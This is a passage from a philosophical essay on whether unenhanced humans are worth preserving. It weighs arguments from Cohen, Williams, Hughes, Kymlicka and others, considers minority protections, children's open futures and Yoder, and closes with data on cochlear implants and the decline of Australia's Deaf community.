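One of Cohen's examples suggests a reply. He didn't want All Souls College in Oxford to lose its identity, even if that would make it better at promoting research. A college exists just as its fellows do, but it outlasts them. If humankind is like a college, it continues by replacing its members, and it could end without anyone destroying any of them. This seems the best way to extend Cohen's argument to people who aren't born yet.

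But Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its identity, not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues observe that plumbing and electricity didn't change that identity, whereas a glass tower in the main quad would have compromised it. Average IQ scores have risen over several generations and people have become less violent, and hardly anyone regrets either change. A defender of the unenhanced kind therefore has to show that enhancement is more like the tower than the plumbing. That would be hard to show for Hanna's memory and easier for Bernal's brains in cylinders.

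Some enhancements may even conserve people. Pugh and colleagues imagine a man, Edward, who takes drugs that give him thirty more years and stop his ageing. He keeps the memory and physical abilities he would otherwise have lost, much as a college keeps its walls by replacing worn stone.

They also suspect that history explains much of the appeal of Cohen's examples. Suppose there was enough material for both statues, and Michelangelo has just finished *Eve* when he thinks of an even better statue that would require destroying it. Destroying *Eve* seems less bad than destroying *David*, which people have admired for centuries, even though both statues exist. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, similarly argues that people who want to bring about as much value as possible can explain many such cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part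 of its value. But if history is what matters, enhanced people could carry it on, since they would have the same ancestors as Ruth and could speak the same languages.

Like Davies, Cohen accepted that large gains can outweigh this bias, but he thought people should then regret what they have given up. He also thought that justice always overrides the bias. Elsewhere he argued that luck shouldn't determine how much people get, and being born with less talent is a matter of luck. Pugh and colleagues conclude that his principles could support some strong forms of genetic enhancement. A society might sometimes achieve the same result by changing its jobs and schools instead. But if it couldn't, or wouldn't, Cohen's bias would be no reason to leave a child at a disadvantage so that unenhanced humans could continue.

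### Williams and the human prejudice

Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, defends loyalty to human beings without claiming that they are the best creatures in the universe. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. Human beings are important to us, and he sees nothing wrong with that. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send as much help as we can without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

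The philosopher Peter Singer calls such preferences "speciesism", a prejudice like racism or sexism. Williams replies that people justify them differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they seldom relied on race alone. They made false claims about intellect or morality, which helped to keep the racist system going. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such claims. Williams grants that this doesn't prove the preference isn't a prejudice, since a critic could say it only shows how deep the prejudice goes.

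Williams then imagines the arrival of benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes instability, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate on principle. Others would resist in the name of humanity, and Williams thinks they would be acting on an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species. We rarely need to express it because no other species on Earth can argue with us.

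He adds that if the collaborators trust only principles that any rational being could share, they might have to agree even if the aliens decided that this part of the universe would be better without us. He writes that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

An enhanced majority might resemble these aliens in being kind, well informed and convinced that Ruth's attachments were getting in the way, but Hanna is still human. Rescuers who heard that human beings were trapped in a fire wouldn't ask which of them had implants. Loyalty to human beings therefore includes Hanna, and probably many generations of her descendants. It would favour Ruth over enhanced people only if those people had changed so much that they no longer counted as human.

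Williams also compares the resisters to Basques defending their identity against another human group. This comparison is closer to Ruth's situation, but it implies that the resisters are defending a way of life, which an enhanced person could also take part in.

Savulescu has replied to Williams by changing who is in the burning building, and *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) repeats and develops his arguments. If the people inside were permanently unconscious, he thinks it far less plausible that we would send as much help as we could. He concludes that in the original case we respond to the victims as persons, beings with capacities such as self-awareness and reasoning, and not simply as members of our species. In another version, a permanently unconscious human being is in one room and a benevolent extraterrestrial, who is a person, is in the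 other. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think that anyone who can save only one must save the extraterrestrial.

The first case is weaker than it looks, because a rescue would do much less for someone who will never wake up. That could explain the smaller effort even if being human is the reason for making any effort at all. The second case is harder for Williams, but it shows only that being a person counts for more than being human. Pugh and colleagues find it at least plausible that one may choose the human being when both rooms contain persons. Patrone (*In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, 2013) takes Williams's side against Savulescu and tries to explain why transhumanists find such views so misguided.

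Williams ends by warning that the hope of improving humanity can come close to hatred of it. Pugh and colleagues answer that wanting to improve ourselves needn't mean hating what we are now. That seems true of Hanna, who wanted a better memory because she loved botany.

### Partiality based on a shared history

Pugh and colleagues think the best argument of this kind starts with ordinary partiality. Most people think that someone on a pier may save their drowning brother instead of two drowning strangers. But it would be wrong to choose one stranger over two on the grounds that the one is of their own race. So only certain relationships justify partiality, and anyone who defends partiality towards humanity has to say what valuable relationship all human beings share.

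One suggested reason to care about human nature is shared history. Only human beings shared the part of history in which they developed the capacities that separate them from other animals. On this account, people can care about human nature because it is theirs, without claiming that it is the best possible nature or that any change would be for the worse.

Pugh and colleagues think partiality toward humanity gives only very weak reasons against enhancement, which apply once people have met their stronger duties to all persons. These reasons couldn't rule out an enhancement needed to protect people's lives. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, for instance, have argued that people may need moral enhancement to stop a small group from destroying humanity. Pugh and colleagues also admit that even these weak objections may rest on a bias as bad as racism if partiality can't reasonably extend to humanity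 as a whole, and that two philosophers who work on partiality, John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, doubt that it can.

Even if the reasons were stronger, they wouldn't favour Ruth over Hanna. The two women share the same human history, and Hanna's enhanced children would inherit it as everyone alive now has. A shared history might justify favouring all of them over a being designed from scratch. Such a history also gives less reason to continue a group than to care for its members, since loving a brother isn't a reason to want more brothers. People often want their family to continue, but few would think it had ended because a granddaughter had an implant.

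### A future we could recognise

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, argues that people should treat keeping humanity human as equal in importance to avoiding extinction. One reason is that present ethics may not apply to beings very different from us. For example, it isn't clear what murder would mean for a digital mind that could copy itself without limit. He also thinks that being human has moral worth apart from happiness. In his view, this explains why *Brave New World* is a dystopia even though its drugged inhabitants are happy, and why the plaster casts of people who died at Pompeii, some of them holding hands, still move us.

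Hoel admits that "human" is a subjective term, so he proposes a "Shakespeare Test". A future passes if people's lives still reflect aspects of Shakespeare's work and they can appreciate it. He expects three kinds of future to fail. In one, parents choose genes for intelligence and competitiveness over empathy, because those traits benefit their own child while empathy largely benefits other people. In another, AI systems that behave intelligently but feel nothing replace conscious beings. In the third, people connect their brains until billions of separate minds merge into one.

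His two reasons don't fit together well. If we can't judge a society very different from ours, we can't know that it would be the horror he calls it. Not knowing might justify caution, as in Agar's argument from species, but it isn't evidence that the society would be bad. His second reason avoids this problem because it gives humanness a value of its own.

But the test doesn't depend on whether anyone is enhanced. Hoel thinks people who had eliminated disease or death could still pass, and points out that many characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. Hanna would pass easily, because Shakespeare would have understood that she is drifting away from an old friend she competed with for a job. So Hoel makes a case for preserving certain relationships and feelings, and against some extreme enhancements, but gives little reason to want unenhanced people to continue.

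He accepts that a recognisably human future might include racism, religious war and even another holocaust. In a comment on the essay, one reader objects that human traits are the danger, especially the tendency to care more about a small inconvenience today than a catastrophe tomorrow. The reader would gladly edit that tendency out. Cohen's point about envy could be a reply, since a fault may be part of a package worth keeping, but it is a poor reply if the fault threatens to destroy the package.

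Some religious believers would reject Williams's starting point and say that human beings matter to God, whatever they think of themselves. *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Ruth and Hanna are both human persons, so a duty to safeguard the human person covers them both. A believer who wanted some people to stay unenhanced would need a further premise, such as that God wants human bodies and brains left as they are.

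### The charge of human-racism

The sociologist James Hughes (2004), in *Humanism for personhood*, calls people who give moral weight to biological humanness "human-racists". He thinks people matter because of their capacity for thought, feeling and conscience, which doesn't depend on their genes any more than on their race or sex. He would therefore extend rights to all persons, including great apes, enhanced people and machines that qualified. Those he criticizes include the bioethicists George Annas and Lori Andrews, who called for a treaty making inheritable genetic enhancement a crime against humanity.

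In *Beyond The Human Race*, Hughes also doubts that there is a clear boundary to defend. Humans share most of their genes with other species, and some of their ancestors had children with Neanderthals. Nobody would deny citizenship to a child of human parents because the child lacked some typical human gene, such as one for hairlessness. He regards humanity as an "imagined community", Benedict Anderson's term for a nation whose members feel a comradeship although most of them never meet. He writes that the posthumans people fear "will be us and our children".

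He also doubts that our descendants will think of themselves as a new species. He compares the idea to sixteenth-century peasants worrying about a future struggle between monarchists and "post-monarchists". We are post-monarchists now, but our loyalties and disputes have little to do with monarchy. Our descendants may likewise care about many things other than whether they are enhanced.

Hughes has a strong case about rights. If Hanna's grandchildren can think, feel and answer for their actions, their genes don't make them count for less. But a person could accept this and still regret the loss of the last unenhanced people, just as someone can treat speakers of every language as equals and still want a dying language to survive. Calling humanity an imagined community doesn't show that it is worthless, either. Nations are also imagined communities in Anderson's sense, and people can have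 good reasons to care about their own.

His charge is harder to answer when someone wants unenhanced humans to continue simply because they are unenhanced. A racist who wants a race to remain "pure" also wants a kind of human to continue, and that wish deserves no weight because nothing of value depends on racial purity. Someone who wants unenhanced humans to continue has to show that something valuable depends on people being unenhanced. Williams's reason, "it's a human being", isn't enough because enhanced people are human beings too.

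The end of unenhanced people could be a loss even if enhanced descendants carried humanity on and all of them flourished. Similarly, many people today are descended from Neanderthals and carry some of their genes, but nobody can meet a Neanderthal or ask one what the world was like. Most people would probably count that as some loss, without thinking that Neanderthals should have avoided having children with other humans.

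### Weighing the loss against people who want to change

Unenhanced humans could continue even if most people were enhanced. Suppose it takes 10,000 people to sustain an unenhanced population. That is one in 800,000 of the world's eight billion people. Nearly everyone who wanted an enhancement could have it without unenhanced humans dying out, so the value of their continuing gives Hanna little reason to refuse her implant.

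The conflict becomes serious when only about 10,000 unenhanced humans are left and some of them want to enhance their children. One couple's choice would make little difference, but if every couple made it, unenhanced humans would die out. If the enhancement also gave each child eighty more healthy years, keeping 10,000 children unenhanced would deprive them of a total of 800,000 healthy years in every generation, and the children would be too young to consent.

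None of these arguments seems strong enough to justify imposing that burden. Large gains and justice both override Cohen's bias. The duties people owe to all persons take priority over partiality towards humanity, and Hoel would allow people to eliminate disease and death. The arguments do give other people a reason to be glad if some adults choose to remain unenhanced, and perhaps to help them.

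The loss of unenhanced humans might also be reversible. If enhanced people kept the means to have unenhanced children, a later generation could bring unenhanced humans back. Their practices would be harder to recover, because people usually learn practices from others who follow them. So a society that cared mainly about these practices might do better to persuade some enhanced people to keep them up than to preserve unenhanced genes.

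Some practices, however, may depend on the limits that enhancement removes. Hanna could take up the long walks again and learn to enjoy them. But Ruth sometimes opens a drawer and finds a plant she collected years ago and had forgotten, and Hanna's memory is now too good for that to happen to her.

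## How protecting a group differs from preventing people from changing

Suppose Ruth and three hundred other unenhanced people start a village with its own school, workshops and small herbarium. They could ask the surrounding country to help pay for the school and to keep printed labels in the country's museums. They could also vote to ban residents from taking implants. Either step might help the village last, but the requests make demands on outsiders, while the ban restricts the villagers themselves.

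The philosopher Will Kymlicka makes this distinction in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) and *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001), where he divides the rights that a minority might claim into external protections and internal restrictions. External protections are rights against the larger society that shield the group from outsiders' economic or political decisions. A group claims internal restrictions against its own members to shield itself from dissent, such as a decision to stop following its customs.

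Kymlicka thinks liberals can accept many external protections but should reject internal restrictions that try to keep a culture pure by limiting members' basic civil or political rights. On the liberal view, a community matters because of what it does for the people in it, so if they no longer find a practice worthwhile, the community has no separate interest in keeping it and no right to stop them from dropping it. External protections also become illegitimate if, instead of making a minority less vulnerable, they let it dominate another group. The three hundred villagers could reasonably ask for labels in museums, but not for a veto over the national budget.

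According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiculturalism, he argues that people's self-respect is tied to the respect their group receives, and that giving up one's own culture is very difficult. Members of a minority have a harder time keeping access to their culture than members of the majority do, so he concludes that they are entitled to special protection.

### Quebec's language laws

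Real policies often combine the two kinds of right. In *The Politics of Recognition*, the philosopher Charles Taylor describes three language laws that Quebec had in the early 1990s. One barred French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, but allowed English-speaking Canadians to do so. Another required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French. The third banned commercial signs in any language other than French.

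The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Quebec's limits on English as an example of a right that restricts non-members to protect a minority's culture. But Quebec's school law also restricted French speakers, whose culture it was meant to protect. For a French-speaking mother who wanted an English education for her son, it worked as an internal restriction, which is one a group places on its own members.

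Taylor defends policies of this kind. He thinks the main purpose of the laws is to make sure that people in the future will want to speak French. Comparing French to a resource like clean air, which a government might keep available for anyone who wants it, leaves out this purpose. He writes that such policies "actively seek to create members of the community". In his view, a society can pursue this goal and still be liberal if it never infringes fundamental liberties, such as free speech, religious freedom and due process. It may restrict lesser privileges, such as choosing the language of a shop sign, when it has a strong reason.

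The Supreme Court of Canada struck down Quebec's ban on languages other than French on signs. The judges said Quebec could reasonably have required French on every sign while allowing other languages beside it. Quebec then kept the ban by using a constitutional clause that lets a legislature override certain court rulings for a limited period.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Multiculturalism*, a collection built around Taylor's essay, replies that conserving species is the wrong model for cultures. A culture lasts by convincing the people who grow up in it to carry it on. The state can make this possible, for example through subsidies and self-administration, but can't guarantee it. A guarantee would take away members' freedom to say no, which Habermas thinks people need to make a heritage their own. He applies this argument even to the Amish. He adds that the richer ways of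 life that industrialisation threatened kept some of their features only by changing.

Another contributor, K. Anthony Appiah, argues that people who want French Canadian culture to survive want their own descendants to carry it on. They wouldn't be satisfied if Canada paid a group of unrelated people to keep the culture going on an island in the South Pacific. Appiah doubts that a society can adopt this aim and still respect those descendants' autonomy. Liberals object when parents press an arranged marriage on a daughter, and he thinks the same objection applies when one generation tries to impose a way of life on the next.

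But Appiah also points out that children have no values to begin with, so adults can't bring them up without passing on some of their own. The freedom to say no therefore has to mean being able to reconsider later, not growing up without anyone's influence. By that standard, Quebec's school law was fairly mild, since someone who went to a French school can still learn English at twenty.

### Where unenhanced people differ from a language group

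A French speaker who learns English still speaks French, but if Ruth takes the implant, she is by definition no longer unenhanced. If everyone in her village freely does the same, the group disappears without anyone having been wronged. The Canadian judges could suggest signs in two languages, but nobody can have an enhanced memory and an unenhanced one at the same time. So a policy that guarantees there will be unenhanced people has to stop some of them from changing. A policy to preserve their practices can avoid this, since enhanced people can keep up those practices too.

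Unenhanced people also may not share a culture. Ruth and an unenhanced fisherman on another continent may have only the lack of an implant in common. The argument from self-respect fits the village, which has its own school and customs, much better than it fits Ruth on her own at the old herbarium.

Another of Kymlicka's arguments does apply to her there. In *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, he denies that liberal states are neutral between cultures. The United States, for example, requires children to learn English at school and most immigrants to learn it before becoming citizens. He concludes that a state that promotes one culture this way has to show that minorities don't need special rights to compensate. Museums without labels and pensions that only enhanced people can understand aren't neutral either, even if their designers never thought about Ruth.

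Kymlicka describes three options for a minority when public institutions operate in someone else's language. Its members can join those institutions and try to negotiate fairer terms, build institutions of their own, or accept a place at the margins, as the Amish do. Immigrants who join can keep their religion and family customs. But Ruth could fully join institutions designed for enhanced people only by taking the implant, so fairer terms for her would require changing the institutions. Kymlicka also sees some of the help immigrants need, such as services in their first language, as transitional, whereas Ruth would need labels for the rest of her life.

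Unenhanced people will be the majority at first. If they claimed minority protections against the first few hundred enhanced people, they would add to their power over a much smaller group.

### Six measures compared

The table sorts six possible measures by whom they restrict and what they mainly protect.

| Measure | Whom it restricts | What it mainly protects | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income guarantee for unenhanced people | Taxpayers | Unenhanced people's welfare | External protection |
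| Jobs reserved for unenhanced people | Employers and enhanced applicants | Their work and influence | External protection |
| Public money for unenhanced schools | Taxpayers | Their practices | External protection, if attendance is voluntary |
| Exit tax on members who enhance | Members who want to enhance | The group's numbers | Internal restriction |
| Ban on enhancement for members | Members who want to enhance | The group's numbers | Internal restriction |
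| Ban on enhancement for everyone | Anyone who wants to enhance | The group's numbers and relative position | Fits neither |

None of the first three forbids anyone to change, but they can still discourage it. Suppose the income guarantee pays Ruth 20,000 a year for as long as she is unenhanced, and the implant would raise her salary by 15,000. Getting the implant would leave her 5,000 a year worse off, so the guarantee works like an exit tax. A government could avoid this by paying the guarantee to everyone with a low income, enhanced or not.

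Reserved jobs give unenhanced people influence as well as money, so the number reserved matters. Reserving one seat in ten on the herbarium's board for people like Ruth might be fair, but reserving half the seats for a twentieth of the staff would give them power over everyone else. School policy can also either support people or restrict them. Public money for the village school helps families who want it, but a rule that village children may attend no other school would limit their families' choices, as Quebec's school law did for French-speaking families.

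An exit tax can be used to share costs or to keep people from leaving. Suppose 100 households share a school's yearly bill of 200,000, so each pays 2,000. If one family enhances and moves away, the other 99 must cover its 2,000. Charging the departing family one more year's share would give the others time to adjust. A charge of 50,000 would far exceed the cost of the family's departure and would serve only to prevent it.

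Whether a ban on members getting implants is acceptable depends on who counts as a member. If people join the village as adults and may leave when they like, the ban resembles a monastery's rule against owning property. But if the law counts every unenhanced person as a member, none of them may change, so for them the fifth measure is the same as the sixth.

The ban for everyone is hard to classify as either an external protection or an internal restriction. It restricts outsiders for the group's sake, as an external protection does, but it also binds the group's own members, as an internal restriction would. External protections also usually limit what outsiders can do to a group, such as buying up its land, whereas this ban limits what people can do to themselves. Taylor distinguishes fundamental liberties from privileges. Control over one's own body and mind seems closer to a fundamental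 liberty than choosing the language of a shop sign does, while using an implant to win a particular job seems more like a privilege. So a society could more easily justify requiring candidates for the curatorship to switch off their devices during the selection test than banning the devices for everyone.

### A limit that people might want for themselves

A general ban meant to give people what they themselves want would need a different defence. If everyone preferred that nobody enhanced, as the two applicants for a single job did when the enhancement was purely positional, a common limit would help them all. A Sunday closing law similarly helps shopkeepers who want the day off but would lose customers to any rival who opened.

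In a hypothetical group of 100 botanists, one will take an implant whatever the others do. The second will do so once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on. All 100 end up with implants, although 99 would have stayed as they were if nobody had gone first. If the second botanist had waited until two colleagues had implants, the process would have stopped at one. So the number of people who take an enhancement is weak evidence of how many wanted it to exist.

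Anomaly and Johnson think such problems are hard to solve without enforceable rules, whether laws or social norms. But they warn that a ban might do more harm than good. If demand is strong, a black market will supply the enhancement less reliably and at a higher price, and inequality would grow because only the richest people will be able to buy it, at home or abroad. Secret enhancement would also undermine the reason for the limit, because people who agreed to hold back if others did would find that others hadn't.

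Blackford (2005), in *Proteus, meet Leviathan*, gives a separate reason for a limit. He thinks human beings invented morality so that they could live together, and that it depends on their natural capacities for empathy and fair bargaining. If the gap in ability between enhanced and unenhanced people became too large, it could strain this social contract and endanger the benefits of living in society. Enhanced people would lose those benefits too, so Hanna would have her own reason to accept a limit.

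This argument supports limiting the gap, which is a narrower aim than preventing enhancement. A society could narrow the gap by helping more people enhance, although that wouldn't close it for people who refuse. Blackford wants the law to restrict individual choice as little as is reasonable, and he objects to statutes that treat enhancement as a crime like theft or fraud. He doesn't say how large a gap would be too large.

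A government that relied on people's shared wish for a limit would need evidence that they had one. It could ask people, before many of them had enhanced, to rank four outcomes:

- Nobody enhances.
- Everyone enhances.
- Only the person answering does.
- Only other people do.

The case for a limit on enhancement requires people to prefer a world where nobody is enhanced to one where everybody is. Their other preferences would show how much enforcement the limit needs. People who most want nobody to be enhanced may only need to know that others are holding back. People who most want to be the only one enhanced will accept a limit but have a reason to cheat.

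Survey answers don't commit anyone to anything, so a pledge would be better evidence. Suppose the botanists decide by secret ballot whether to join an agreement that takes effect only if 90 of the 100 join. Each member deposits a month's pay and loses it if they take an implant. Anyone who joins gives up the option of an implant in return for the others' restraint.

Researchers could also compare workplaces where pay and promotion depend on outdoing colleagues with workplaces where they don't. If people mostly accept an implant in the first kind and mostly turn it down in the second, competition is probably why they accept it. If they accept it equally often in both, they seem to want it for its own sake, and a limit wouldn't give them what they want.

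Even strong evidence about most people would not apply to someone like Hanna, who would have wanted a better memory even if no other botanist had one. A Sunday closing law has the same fault, because Jewish shopkeepers who already close on Saturdays lose a second day's trade. The more such people there are, and the more they would lose, the weaker the case for a limit that binds everyone. A pledge that binds only those who sign it, or a rule about a particular contest, would restrict them much less.

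### Whether people can really leave

Some liberals would allow the villagers to ban implants as long as anyone could leave, but they disagree about what being able to leave requires. As Kymlicka reports, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks a formal legal right to leave is enough. Joseph Raz thinks people must also know what options exist outside and have the general skills to succeed there. Susan Moller Okin thinks even this is too weak, particularly for women, and wants the state to act against sexist practices and stereotypes that make leaving hard or impossible.

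Marlies Galenkamp traces the disagreement between Kymlicka and Kukathas to the value each considers central to liberalism. Kymlicka thinks it is autonomy, so a minority's culture deserves protection only to the extent that it supports its members' autonomy. Kukathas gives priority to tolerance, which leaves more room for groups that don't encourage their members to choose for themselves.

Suppose a woman of thirty in Ruth's village wants an implant. Kukathas would consider her free to leave if nobody stops her. Raz would also ask whether she has learned what implants do and could hold a job outside the village. Okin would ask whether the village expects daughters, but not sons, to stay and nurse their parents.

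Biology may add another obstacle. If an implant had to be in place by the age of ten, a villager could reach eighteen with full legal rights, a good education and enough money, and still be unable to join the enhanced population. To keep that option open, someone else would have had to choose the implant for her when she was a child.

People may also want to leave the enhanced population. A surgeon might be able to remove Hanna's implant, but nobody could restore the original genes of someone who was edited as an embryo. Someone whose interests have changed as much as Hanna's may no longer see any reason to return.

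Each departure also makes life harder for those who stay, who have to keep the school and workshops going with fewer people. But if members must be free to say no, as Habermas argues, those who stay can't insist that others stay too. At most they can ask those who leave to help with the cost.

### Children and the open future

Adults who stay unenhanced may also make that choice for their children. The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972, excerpted on the website Teaching American History). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers, two from the Old Order Amish and one from a related Mennonite church, kept their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, out of school after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father five dollars. The fathers objected that high school taught competition and worldly success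 during the years when a child had to learn farm work and prepare for adult baptism.

The Court sided with the parents. It accepted testimony that the law could destroy Amish communities as they then existed, because members would have to assimilate or move somewhere more tolerant. Wisconsin argued that children who later left the Amish would be poorly equipped for life. The Court called this speculative, because the state had no specific evidence that people were leaving or that those who left would burden society.

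Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in part, thought the Court had left out the children's interests. If parents kept a child out of high school, he wrote, the child would be "forever barred" from the diversity of the modern world. He wanted the courts to ask children who were mature enough what they wanted. The exemption protected the Amish from the state, but it could also be an internal restriction on a fifteen-year-old who wanted to stay in school.

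The decision would give Ruth's village little help. The Court insisted that the Amish claim was religious. It contrasted the Amish with Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond for reasons it called philosophical and personal, and so outside the protection of the religion clauses. Ruth, who stays unenhanced because she loves odd specimens, is more like Thoreau. The Court also thought that one or two more years of school would make little difference. A missed embryo edit, unlike two missed years of school, can't be made up later.

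In a 1980 paper, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". On his view, adults hold some rights in trust for a child and must not close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, calls Yoder a test case for this right. Writers on reproductive technology have since used the right to argue against cloning, genetic selection and genetic engineering, although *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* notes considerable dispute about how these practices would threaten it.

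The same right can also count in favour of enhancing a child. Suppose nine jobs in ten come to require an implant that works only if surgeons fit it by the age of ten. Parents who refuse it close most careers to their daughter, but if they accept it, she may never be able to enjoy the kind of work that Ruth does. Each choice offers options that the other doesn't, so her parents can't simply pick the larger set. They have to decide which options are worth more, and villagers and enhanced people would probably disagree about that.

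The result also depends on what other families do. While few children are enhanced, an unenhanced child has about as many careers to choose from as ever, so her parents don't need to enhance her to keep her future open. Once most children are enhanced, her parents may have a strong reason to enhance her too, and each family that does so narrows the prospects of the children who remain unenhanced. A parent who wants to keep a daughter's future open could therefore consistently vote for a common limit today and, if the vote fails, enhance her ten years later.

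Habermas later objected to genetic enhancement in *The Future of Human Nature*. He worried that people whose parents had chosen their genes for a purpose might be unable to see themselves as the sole authors of their lives. Teenagers can challenge and reject the way their parents raised them, but they have no similar way to reject a gene their parents chose. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would have agreed.

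This argument is stronger against some edits than others. A boy whose parents chose long fingers so that he would be a pianist may feel that they planned his life, although he can still refuse to practise. A better general memory would help him with nearly any plan of his own. Parents can also plan a child's life by refusing an enhancement. If villagers turn down an early implant so that their son will never be able to leave, they take away the freedom to say no that Habermas wanted members of every culture to have.

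When an enhancement works just as well in adults, as Hanna's did, parents can respect both Feinberg's right and Habermas's objection by waiting and letting the child decide. But when the technology works best early in life, waiting reduces how much the child could later benefit from it. Hearing parents already face that problem when they decide whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant.

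## What cochlear implants did to Deaf communities

The parents of a deaf baby usually have to decide about a cochlear implant before the child can talk or sign. About nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, and many of these parents have chosen the implant. The implant is the best documented case of a neural device that changes its recipients and so helps to shrink a group that many of them would otherwise have joined.

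A cochlear implant has one part behind the ear and another that a surgeon places under the skin. A microphone picks up sound, a processor selects and arranges it, and a transmitter sends the signal to a receiver, which turns it into electric pulses. Electrodes carry the pulses to different regions of the hearing nerve, bypassing the damaged parts of the ear. Users are deaf again when they take off the outer part. The implant doesn't restore normal hearing, and users need time and therapy to learn what the signals mean, according to NIDCD, the US government's research institute for deafness. *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* (Zeng, 2022) reports that users recognise 70% to 80% of sentences correctly in quiet, on average, and that this has hardly improved since the early 1990s for people with a single implant. Users miss subtle changes in pitch because the electrodes are too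 far from the nerve, according to the physics publisher AIP.

### Deafness as membership of a language group

An implant is an ordinary treatment for someone who loses their hearing at sixty. Many people who have been deaf since early childhood see implants differently. They think of themselves as a minority with its own language, and they write "Deaf" for the community and "deaf" for the physical condition.

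Sparrow (2005), in *Defending Deaf Culture*, finds that Deaf communities have a stronger claim to be cultures than many other groups that call themselves cultures. Signed languages have their own vocabularies and grammars, and Deaf people have their own schools, clubs and sporting competitions. Being deaf isn't enough to make someone a member, because members sign and take part in these institutions. Van Steenwyk, in *Going, going, but not gone*, puts the Australian community at about 7,000 members, including some hearing people who sign almost like natives, and the country's deaf population at about 20,000.

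Deaf people also remember earlier attempts to make them speak. In 1880, a congress of educators in Milan, all but one of them hearing, declared speech the better method for teaching deaf children. Schools across Europe began to ban signing in classrooms, and many Deaf teachers lost their jobs. When surgeons started giving implants to young children, some Deaf people saw this as another attempt by hearing people to replace their language, and a few called it genocide.

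The US National Association of the Deaf protested in 1990 when regulators approved implants for children over two. As Sparrow notes in *Implants and ethnocide*, the association dropped its strongest criticisms in 2000 and instead emphasised that parents should make an informed choice after learning about deaf people's experiences.

### What happened to the numbers

About 219,000 people worldwide had received implants by December 2010, according to an older NIDCD fact sheet, *Cochlear Implants*. Manufacturers had registered about 736,900 implanted devices by December 2019, though some people have two. *Equitable access to cochlear implants* puts the number of recipients at one million by 2021 or 2022.

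*Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years* estimates that only 2.5% of profoundly deaf people worldwide have a cochlear implant, and at most 20% in rich countries. These figures combine all ages, so they are a poor guide to the share of deaf children with implants, which matters most to a Deaf community. In Australia, that share was already very high in 2004 and rising fast, according to the linguist Trevor Johnston.

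Johnston (2006), in *W(h)ither the deaf community?*, warns that the Australian Deaf community could disappear within half a lifetime, and its language, Auslan, with it. He bases this on school enrolments, census figures and hearing tests of newborns, which all pointed to fewer deaf children than people had assumed. He names better medical care, the move of deaf pupils into ordinary schools, and genetic science as causes alongside implants. Hyde (2006), in *Comments on 'W(h)ither the deaf community?'*, accepts that fewer children were being born deaf but doubts that the fall would be as fast, or do as much damage to the community, as Johnston feared.

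In *Issues in the Creation of a Digital Archive of a Signed Language*, Johnston and Schembri describe the community a few years after the warning. Most deaf signers were over 40, and no more than 600 had learned Auslan from deaf parents. Many of the residential schools where others had learned it had closed decades earlier, and enrolments at the remaining deaf schools were falling. Many children with implants never encountered Auslan, or did so only much later. Jones (2019) reports in *Where will deaf is me be* that a group of deaf people in Britain who had attended mainstream schools had worried since 2005 about the falling number of deaf children learning British Sign Language.

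Later census counts seem to show the opposite of what Johnston predicted. Deaf Connect's *Auslan User Statistics* (2022) gives the figures for 2001 and 2021. Deaf Children Australia's *Auslan in Australia* reports a 60.6% rise between 2016 and 2021, and the 2016 figure in the table is calculated from that.

| Year | Number | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | About 6,500 | Deaf users of Auslan at their peak, by Johnston's estimate |
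| 2001 | 5,306 | People who reported using Auslan at home |
| 2016 | About 10,100 | People who reported using Auslan at home |
| 2021 | 16,242 | People who reported using Auslan at home, on a form that now gave Auslan as an example |

The new wording probably explains some of the last rise, but the count had nearly doubled before the wording changed. Earlier censuses also missed people. According to figures in the Department of Social Services' *Report on supply and demand for Auslan interpreters*, the 2001 count was more than a thousand below Johnston's estimate for deaf signers alone. Better reporting may therefore account for part of the growth.

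The bigger problem is that the census asks about language, while Johnston was writing about deaf people. Deafness Forum's *16,000 people use Auslan* points out that the 2021 figure includes hearing users, such as the children of Deaf adults. Hearing people also learn Auslan at school, and The City Journal reports that 31,355 students were learning it in Victoria's government schools in 2020. Auslan could therefore gain users while fewer deaf children grow up with it. Hodge, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Auslan signers through the 2022 Deaf Census*, call statistics on signing Deaf people "extremely limited". Their survey reached 846 deaf Auslan users, but it was open to anyone, so it can't give a total.

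The census figures are evidence against a rapid collapse of the language. They don't refute Johnston's projection about the community, and half a lifetime from 2004 would run into the 2040s. Australia scheduled another census for August 2026, which will give a better comparison if its form prompts for Auslan in the same way. The comparison would still need to separate deaf users from hearing ones and the young from the old.

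It is also hard to say how much of the decline implants caused. Johnston, quoted by the Endangered Languages Project, says the number of deaf Auslan users peaked in the early 1980s and began to fall in the mid-1990s. American regulators first approved implants in the mid-1980s, and only for adults, so implants can hardly explain why the number stopped growing. They could have sped up the later fall by reducing the number of children who learned to sign.

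The community also lost places to meet. The Stanmore club in Sydney, which many members called home, closed in 1993. In 2006, van Steenwyk held discussions with eight Deaf Australians, some of whom feared that young people were "drifting" towards the hearing world. The group was very small and included nobody under 27.

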